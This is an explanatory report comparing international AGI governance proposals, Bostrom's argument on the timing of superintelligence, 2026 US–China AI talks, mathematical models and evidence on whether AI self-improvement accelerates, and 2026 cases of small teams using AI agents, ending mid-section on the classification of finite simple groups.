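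Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes its model from an organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites. Other writers had looked to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. The paper argues for Intelsat instead, on the expectation that people will use AGI mainly for commerce, rather than for war or science.

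The table compares this plan with the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps computers carry out while training a model.

| | Joint project | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Nine founding countries, then other countries and large companies that buy shares | The US and China first, then as many countries as possible |
| Who decides | Countries vote according to their shares, and the US holds 52% | A US–China council, which can admit other countries |
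| Who benefits | Shareholders, plus all countries that keep the rules, which divide 10% of the shares | Everyone keeps today's AI, and nobody gets more powerful general systems |
| How members detect cheating | Oversight of any outside training run above 10²⁷ operations | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers |

The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could buy in later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list to make that more likely. It admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks this may be the only feasible way to get any real international control.

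The US could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The eight founders other than the US hold 15% of the votes between them, so all nine voting together just reach two-thirds.

Companies can buy shares but can't vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23% on general sale, and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. The need for six founders would then be the only formal check on the US in major decisions, and the plan's draft treaty omits that condition.

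Forethought also wants physical safeguards against a US takeover. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If possible, the project would encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The treaty would also ban any AI loyal to one country or person.

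Outsiders that kept the rules would get some of the benefit but very little of the control. They would get access to some of the models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10%. Half of that 10% would be split equally among countries and half by population, so even India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get only about 0.9% of the total.

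### Waiting together

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousandth of Forethought's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. By their figures, training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

Members of the agreement would locate existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The agreement would allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and people could go on using existing models.

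The plan also restricts research, because better methods would gradually make limits on hardware less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and nobody would be monitoring runs below 10²². They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, which makes the research easier to monitor.

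They concede that the agreement would fail if a different kind of AI that needed much less computing succeeded. Byrnes expects researchers to train the brain-like AI he describes on about ten data-centre chips, which might well fall below the agreement's limit of 16. The basement scenario is therefore the hardest for the agreement to prevent.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in solving alignment problems (how to give AI the aims its developers intend) and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. So the halt might eventually lead to a joint project. Barnett and Scher had earlier proposed building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development, before governments decide whether to use it. This requires less of governments that still disagree about the danger.

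### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the strongest argument against waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model assumes that people alive now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. An immediate launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would therefore raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

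Bostrom compares launching AGI now with never launching it. When he assumes that safety improves over time, the best choice is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. If the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow, the best delay is much longer, and in the most extreme case the best choice in the model is never to launch.

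Bostrom's argument also complicates the appeal to fairness. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so an agreement that gave their interests extra weight might set an earlier date than one that weighted everyone's equally.

The calculation covers only people alive today. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the question of how best to reduce existential risk, and that other factors matter too. Someone who cares about everyone who might live in the future would accept a much longer delay for a small gain in safety.

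A short delay can be worthwhile even if we count only people alive today. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a successful transition would end all those deaths at once, a year's delay would still save more lives than were lost to it, on average, as long as it lowered the chance of the transition killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The first year of testing might easily do that, but the thirtieth probably would not unless research was going very slowly.

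Better medicine would also change the answer. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years might then be no worse for them than waiting ten years is now. He does not estimate how likely this is.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom and the supporters of a halt disagree about how much future generations count, how dangerous an early launch would be, and how quickly more research would make it safer.

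### Power, cheating and refusal

A body strong enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could make the world more totalitarian, and that an exemption for national security would move the work into the military. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that leaving superintelligence to a handful of people is worse, and that multilateral control and narrow legal powers would reduce the danger of abuse.

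That reply works better for a halt than for a joint project. Inspectors enforcing a halt would have a great deal of power over computing but no superintelligence, while the managers of a joint project would eventually have both. Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations, and relies on each member's fear of the others to restrain the project.

Cheating is a problem for either plan. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the US alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a US–China pause without wider enforcement might last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Even a worldwide agreement could fail if a member ran a covert project. Leaders who suspected such a project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

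If the existing chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a country would need perhaps a decade or more to break out. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI. That choice makes their agreement easier to accept, but a country that violated it openly could break out much sooner.

Some people won't want to take part, however good the terms. In October 2000 Sandberg told the Extropians list that refusing was completely acceptable if people chose according to their own values. He thought refusals would add to human diversity, but that those who went ahead should tell the others honestly what they were missing.

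His answer suits a world where people enhance themselves, since each person can accept or refuse an upload. But no one can opt out of living on the same planet as a superintelligent machine. Under universal agreement, some people could therefore stay as they are, but the agreement would have to protect them, including those who voted against the transition.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

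In May 2026, the leaders of the US and China agreed to open government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, the two countries established a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

The dialogue is less ambitious than its US name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", suggests. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to justify using the channel.

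Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Sandberg would have seen this as a small step towards openness, though it falls well short of inspection.

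After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US tightened China's access to advanced chips the same week. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Neither the September texts nor the November understanding, as Bessent described it, limits how capable an AI either country may build.

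Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South. If China and these countries become a separate bloc, it would be harder for a project led by the US and its allies to represent humanity.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. The promises were voluntary and did not bind the companies to stop together. In a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US and Chinese governments use their AI dialogue to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

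## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Clemmensen and Sandberg agreed in 1998 that they differed mainly over whether one discovery lets its users quickly make the next. The answer also affects how much warning governments would get if somebody broke an agreement. A simple growth law puts the question in numbers:

I′ = c·I^p

I is capability, I′ is how fast it grows, and c scales the overall pace. The exponent p sets how strongly capability speeds its own growth. At p = 0, a more capable system improves no faster than a less capable one. At p = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of growth, and at p = 2 it quadruples it. Many of the more elaborate models in Sandberg's review behave much like this one.

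### Three kinds of growth

If capability starts at 1, then after t years it is e^(ct) when p = 1, and (1 + (1 − p)·c·t)^(1/(1 − p)) for any other p. The table uses c = 0.1 per year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

At p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second takes 11.7. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. At p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

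Early growth is weak evidence of whether p is above or below 1. After ten years, capability is 2.6 at p = 0.9 and 2.9 at p = 1.1, a difference that would be hard to measure. After fifty years, it is 58 at p = 0.9 and 1,024 at p = 1.1.

### Why nothing reaches infinity

In 1960 a well-known model fitted world population to a curve like the one for p = 2. Thorstad notes that the curve reached infinity in 2026. Population growth fell below the curve in the 1970s, when people began having fewer children. Growth in any real system must also fall below such a curve eventually, because the system will run short of energy, materials or useful things left to discover. Sandberg compares the point where the curve becomes infinite to the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. A model of this kind may still describe the earlier growth well, and that growth could include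 an enormous rise in capability.

Another reason is that an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work, whereas the equation assumes continuous improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time for each such cycle the "generation time". He proves that, however fast the gains per generation grow, capability can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If they do, even a fixed gain per generation is enough.

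Suppose that p = 2 and c = 0.1, as before, but each generation takes a year. Capability after ten years is then about 6, instead of infinite. Growth is still explosive, and capability passes 16,000 in year fifteen. Ord regards this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, as the normal case for a self-improving AI.

He contrasts it with a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, there is a limit to how fast chip factories and training runs can become. Such limits matter even more for people who enhance themselves. If a round of enhancement takes a decade, as Yudkowsky guessed for changes to the brain, a high p won't produce a transition in weeks.

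### Hanson's engineer

In his comment for the 1998 symposium on Vinge, Hanson described how people arrive at the explosive case. They imagine an engineer who repeatedly works to become 1% smarter, and they assume the work never gets harder. If the first 1% takes five weeks, the same step takes half as long once the engineer is twice as capable. The p = 2 column of the table shows this case.

Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. If the next 1% improvement gets harder in exact proportion to the engineer's capability, the two effects cancel and p is 1. If difficulty grows faster than capability, p is below 1 and each 1% improvement takes longer than the last.

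He thought experience suggested that improvement slows down. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so later years of schooling add less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but the rise had not sped up. Computers had made engineers much more capable, but their design problems had also become harder, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up either.

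None of these people could rewrite their own brains, so Yudkowsky would not have accepted them as cases of self-improvement. AI now provides closer cases. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, which found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This is almost exactly the job Hanson described. To learn anything about p, we would need to know how much work the next 1% took.

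### Thorstad's case and a reply to it

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies kept putting in more people and money. Thorstad argues that replacing the people with AI would not help, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

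He adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the process would be only ten times as fast. Physical limits add to the slowdown. He also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

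Because claims of explosive growth are extraordinary, Thorstad thinks their defenders must provide extraordinary evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available.

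The best reply is that, although ideas get harder to find, the supply of researchers could grow faster than the difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this could happen once AI does the research.

Bloom's figures, which Thorstad uses against an intelligence explosion, show how progress could speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Chips went through about 21 doublings in 43 years while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling would double the available effort, which is far more than the extra 14% needed.

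This calculation assumes that computing can replace everything else that went into the research, including laboratories and factories, which is plainly untrue of chips. The reply is therefore weaker against Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks than against his argument about fishing.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. But much of that growth comes from people buying more chips, so it could speed up research even if AI added little to its own improvement.

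Thorstad's point about intelligence and computing depends partly on the choice of scale. He cites chess programs, whose ratings rose linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds against the same opponent by roughly ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in odds. Intelligence has no agreed scale, and the same history can give p = 0 on one scale and p = 1 on another.

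### Estimates for AI software

Economists avoid some of this trouble by measuring efficiency, meaning how much computing a program needs to do a given job. They define r as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, then each doubling comes sooner than the last when r is above 1. This is the same threshold as p = 1. The chip figures above give an r of about 5.

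For AI software the evidence is less clear. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below 1.

The ranges are wide because nobody recorded the necessary data at the time. Two groups measured how fast image-recognition software became more efficient. One found that efficiency doubled every nine months, and the other found that it doubled every sixteen. The same calculation gives r = 3 with the first figure and r = 1.7 with the second. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, looks at computer chess, among other fields, and notes that frequent records of software progress are rare. Epoch AI's article *The least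 understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold.

The same article suggests that much of what looks like better algorithms may be better training data. Much of the rest may come from a few changes that help mainly in very large training runs. A team without a large computer could know about those changes and still benefit little from them.

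Even if r starts above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose r starts at 1.7 and falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limit, at ten billion times its starting efficiency. r would drop below 1 after about four tenfold gains, so the loop would speed up until software was about 10,000 times as efficient as at the start, and then slow down.

Ord points out that this kind of growth is an explosion of labour. It gives a project many more AI researchers of the same quality, but getting smarter ones is a separate step. He treats it as a lower bound, since the project could also have those researchers work on making a smarter AI.

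### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

AI researchers need compute, the processing power for training and running AI, to test their ideas. If the number of researchers doubles every month but the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers may have to wait to run their tests.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how far the companies shifted their spending as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the elasticity is above 1, research effort can keep growing without more compute, but if it is below 1, the fixed amount of compute eventually limits that growth.

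The two estimates of the elasticity between compute and labour point to opposite answers. Counting raw compute gives 2.58, so each can easily replace the other. Accounting for the fact that experiments have to grow along with the largest models gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

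The next table shows how this changes p if r = 1.7 and nothing is lost when many researchers work at once. The middle row assumes that compute and labour matter equally.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | p with a fixed amount of compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1.41 |
| Exactly 1 | 0.91 |
| Below 1 | 0.41 |

So uncertainty about compute alone can change which side of the threshold the loop appears to be on. Whitfill and Wu don't say which of their answers is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because one news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Their second answer is especially sensitive to this assumption.

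AI might also learn to get more from small experiments. If it could predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run many more useful tests. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for such predictions but assumes that AI would be no better at them than people are.

Time may be a tighter limit than chips. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that makes progress by testing ideas. Intelligence affects which idea the agent picks, but every test takes the same time. A perfect chooser can be at most ten times as fast as an agent that picks the best idea one time in ten and otherwise guesses. When each test took a hundred times as long, even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. The tenfold limit follows from the simulation's assumptions, which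 don't let a smarter agent design quicker tests or learn more from each one. Still, running more copies of an AI doesn't shorten a two-month training run whose result they all need. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page concludes that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated all the research.

Some tasks may also stay with humans for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that must all be done, some of which AI cannot yet do. Running more copies of an AI speeds up the tasks it can do, but the human tasks then limit the overall pace. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more kinds of work as well as become cheaper.

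### What is happening inside the laboratories

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, and they assumed that AI had done none of the research up to then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence about the loop. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

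METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

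Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure. Outsiders therefore have to take that figure, the most important one for our question, largely on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers must have become to explain the doubling. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better software, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, their labour must have become four to nine times as productive. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be around ten. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

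The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had judged that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Counting lines of code is not much better. One commenter discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, observed that making code easier to produce lets a team try more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

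METR's finding is evidence against the most pessimistic view of compute, that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. If that were true, AI labour could hardly have doubled the pace while compute grew no faster than before. The elasticity is therefore probably well above zero, at least for now, though it could still be below 1.

It is harder to work out what the doubling implies about p. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the infinite point. If the pace doubled smoothly over one year, the time left fell from two years to one. This agrees with Cotra's remark that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If the pace instead rose by a factor of 1.4, two and a half years would be left, and with a factor of 1.1, ten years.

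We can also estimate p. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that progress in 2025 was equivalent to increasing training compute thirtyfold every year. If the loop alone then doubled that pace in a year, p would be about 1.15. Even a value this close to 1 implies an explosion within a year or so, because progress was already very fast.

But METR compared only two periods, which cannot show whether progress keeps accelerating or sped up just once. Perhaps AI took over most of the programming in late 2025 and gave research a large one-time boost. In the growth law, that would raise c and leave p unchanged, and progress would settle at its new pace or slow down again. We could distinguish the two by checking whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing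 returns, but a year or so of faster progress may be too short for them to appear.

The current evidence fits values of p from somewhat below 1 to somewhat above it. The most dramatic stories assume p = 2 in the equation I′ = c·I^p, but measurements of AI software don't support that value. The new data make a value above 1 more plausible than when Thorstad wrote, but they come from one company that was adding compute throughout.

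### A loop that runs on compute

A company that keeps buying chips raises c every year, so its progress can keep accelerating for a while even if p is slightly below 1. If a team has a fixed supply of chips, whether its progress keeps accelerating depends on p alone.

The size of that supply matters more as AI takes over the research, because the same chips then run both the researchers and their experiments. A team with a hundredth of the compute has a hundredth of each. If research speed falls in proportion, c is a hundred times smaller, and in the p = 2 example the infinite point moves from year 10 to year 1,000. The delay is shorter if large numbers of AI researchers get in one another's way. If a hundred times the compute gave only ten times the research speed, the small team would reach the same point in year 100.

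So the loop that METR measured favours whoever has the most compute. A few employees with control of a large company's data centres could in principle run it, but they would be a small team only in headcount, since they would depend on everyone who paid for and built the hardware. An independent team would need a method that uses very little compute, like the brain-like design that Byrnes expects. The measurements of today's language models give almost no evidence of how fast such a design would improve.

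## How many people and how much equipment the transition needs

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium on Vinge, Sandberg asked how large a group must be to keep developing new technology indefinitely on its own. He guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

He began by arguing that as knowledge grows, it gets harder for anyone to keep up, so people specialise. Information technology helps somewhat, but the number of possible combinations of fields grows much faster than the number of fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A development project may need specialists in many fields, which sets a minimum size, and a small group that hired all the experts it lacked would no longer be small.

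Sandberg didn't offer a calculation, but a crude one gives a number in his range. Suppose modern technology depends on 10,000 specialities, and each needs 100 people to train newcomers, try different approaches and catch one another's mistakes. That makes a million workers, roughly as many as Slovenia has. The 10,000 and the 100 are invented, so the total isn't evidence for his estimate. The group could be smaller if fewer specialities needed people or if each needed fewer of them, and AI might bring about both.

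Much also depends on the word "indefinitely". A group that wants to keep going for ever has to replace its chips when they wear out, so it needs chip factories and everything that supplies them, but a team that expects to finish in two years can buy its chips beforehand. Sandberg could therefore be right about the minimum group, and a small team could still complete the transition using what others had already made.

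Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs almost as soon as anyone knows how to build one, and he thinks such AIs could learn to keep the world running without people after very little preparation. No humans would then be needed, but a population of machines would still have to do the work of Sandberg's small nation.

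### How small groups lose what they know

Small populations have sometimes lost technology. The most debated case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, with around two dozen kinds of tools. Their ancestors had made bone tools, but archaeologists find fewer and fewer in later layers, and none from the last 3,500 years or so.

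In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how this could happen without anyone becoming less intelligent. Everyone in a population of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but now and then somebody gets lucky or has a good idea and does better. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

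where α is how far a typical attempt falls short of the best member's skill, β is how widely the attempts vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the population. A larger population makes more attempts, so it is more likely to produce an exceptionally good one. Skill grows if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577), and it declines if N is below that.

| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Smallest population that keeps the skill |
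|---|---|
| 8 | About 1,700 |
| 9 | About 4,500 |
| 10 | About 12,400 |

On these figures, an island of 4,000 people could keep a skill of difficulty 8 but would gradually lose one of difficulty 9. Henrich suggested that Tasmanians lost their hardest techniques because the sea had cut them off from a much larger population of teachers.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 by counting the kinds of tools that ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering seafood. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had about 250 times as many people and between five and six times as many kinds of tools. The relationship was loose, though. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds, while the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had 19.

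An experiment can rule out differences between islands. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. Players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and could learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they had started with, made improvements more often, and were more likely to keep both techniques in use.

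Critics doubt that population explains much outside the laboratory. Studies of hunter-gatherers on the continents have tended to find that people make more elaborate tools where the risk of going hungry is higher, regardless of population size. Dwight Read made a similar argument about Tasmania, where a simple tool kit may have been good enough. Henrich's model assumes that people learn from the best practitioner, but in 2016 Krist Vaesen and three co-authors objected that people in small societies don't generally do so. Kline and Boyd replied to the continental studies that those groups could learn from their neighbours, so the size of one group is a poor measure of how many teachers it had. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test anywhere except on islands.

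Experimental results also conflict. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues asked 543 people to make paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four people from the previous round. Flight distances improved over the rounds only for those who saw one person's planes. People with more examples had better planes available to copy, but they may have had too much to take in.

No one can estimate from this evidence how many people a chip industry needs, because it covers island populations and groups of at most 16 players, none of whom had to make anything as complicated as a bicycle. It does give some support to Sandberg's general point that maintaining a difficult body of knowledge can take more people than using it.

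Henrich's mechanism also works differently for software, because a computer can copy a program exactly. If α is zero, the minimum population falls below one, and a single learner never loses a skill. Adding learners still helps as long as they try different things, but each one adds less. In the formula, a thousand learners improve about 13 times as fast as one, and a million only about 25 times as fast. With that many learners, variety may matter more than numbers. In a later experiment, Derex and Boyd found that partly separated subgroups produced more complex solutions than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work. A company running a million copies of one model would have to keep them from all settling on the same idea.

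### What an AI laboratory needs

The number of people who build a language model varies widely. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors, and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from the end of 2024, has about 200. These counts are a rough guide because companies differ in whom they credit. In January 2026 Arcee AI, an American start-up with about thirty employees, released a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A team of that size can now train a large language model from scratch, though not one of the best.

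Their budgets differ even more. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. Arcee's $20 million is more informative because it covers about six months of work, including staff and the use of 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that it planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year. That is about 9,000 times Arcee's budget, although it pays for much besides training models.

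A small team can have a large budget. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a company founded solely to build superintelligence, had reportedly raised about $3 billion with around 20 employees, or about $150 million per employee. Investors evidently thought a team of that size might succeed, but only with more equipment than 20 people could ordinarily afford.

All these companies depend on the same few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. It prints their finest features with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. Three companies make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. At the end of 2024, TSMC had more than 80,000 employees and ASML more than 40,000. ASML alone buys from about 5,000 suppliers. With the memory makers, mines and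 power companies included, the total number of people probably easily reaches the population of Sandberg's small nation.

Vinding would count all of these people as part of what makes an AI capable. Even Byrnes's basement team, with 0–30 person-years of research, would train its AI on a gaming card from the same supply chain. But it would need only one card, and shops have already sold millions of them.

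### What a few people did with AI agents in 2026

In 2026, several small teams used AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, for work that had previously needed large groups. The best-documented cases come from mathematics and codebreaking.

#### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. A computer can check such a proof if somebody rewrites it in a language like Lean, which requires every step, including those that mathematicians leave out as obvious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to write a proof of the theorem in Lean in 2024, and people expected it to take years.

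Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

One researcher directed the work, but it still took a lot of thinking. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 11 days, or about 6,300 a second. If the tokens were ordinary English, nearly 1,900 people would have to talk day and night to match that rate.

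Earlier attempts had failed because the agents, after some initial progress, lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Sandberg might have recognised this problem, which can arise even though software copies perfectly. The effort succeeded once the agents used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. It maps which theorems depend on which, so that agents can see what to prove next, and describes each result in plain language, so that they can find and reuse it.

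The agents also followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof by three other mathematicians, and started from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics that a large community had built over years. The model was internal, and outsiders could not use it. However, Anthropic also reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to what an independent team could afford. Using three personal subscriptions, agents took three days to write a computer-checked proof that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

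#### The enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

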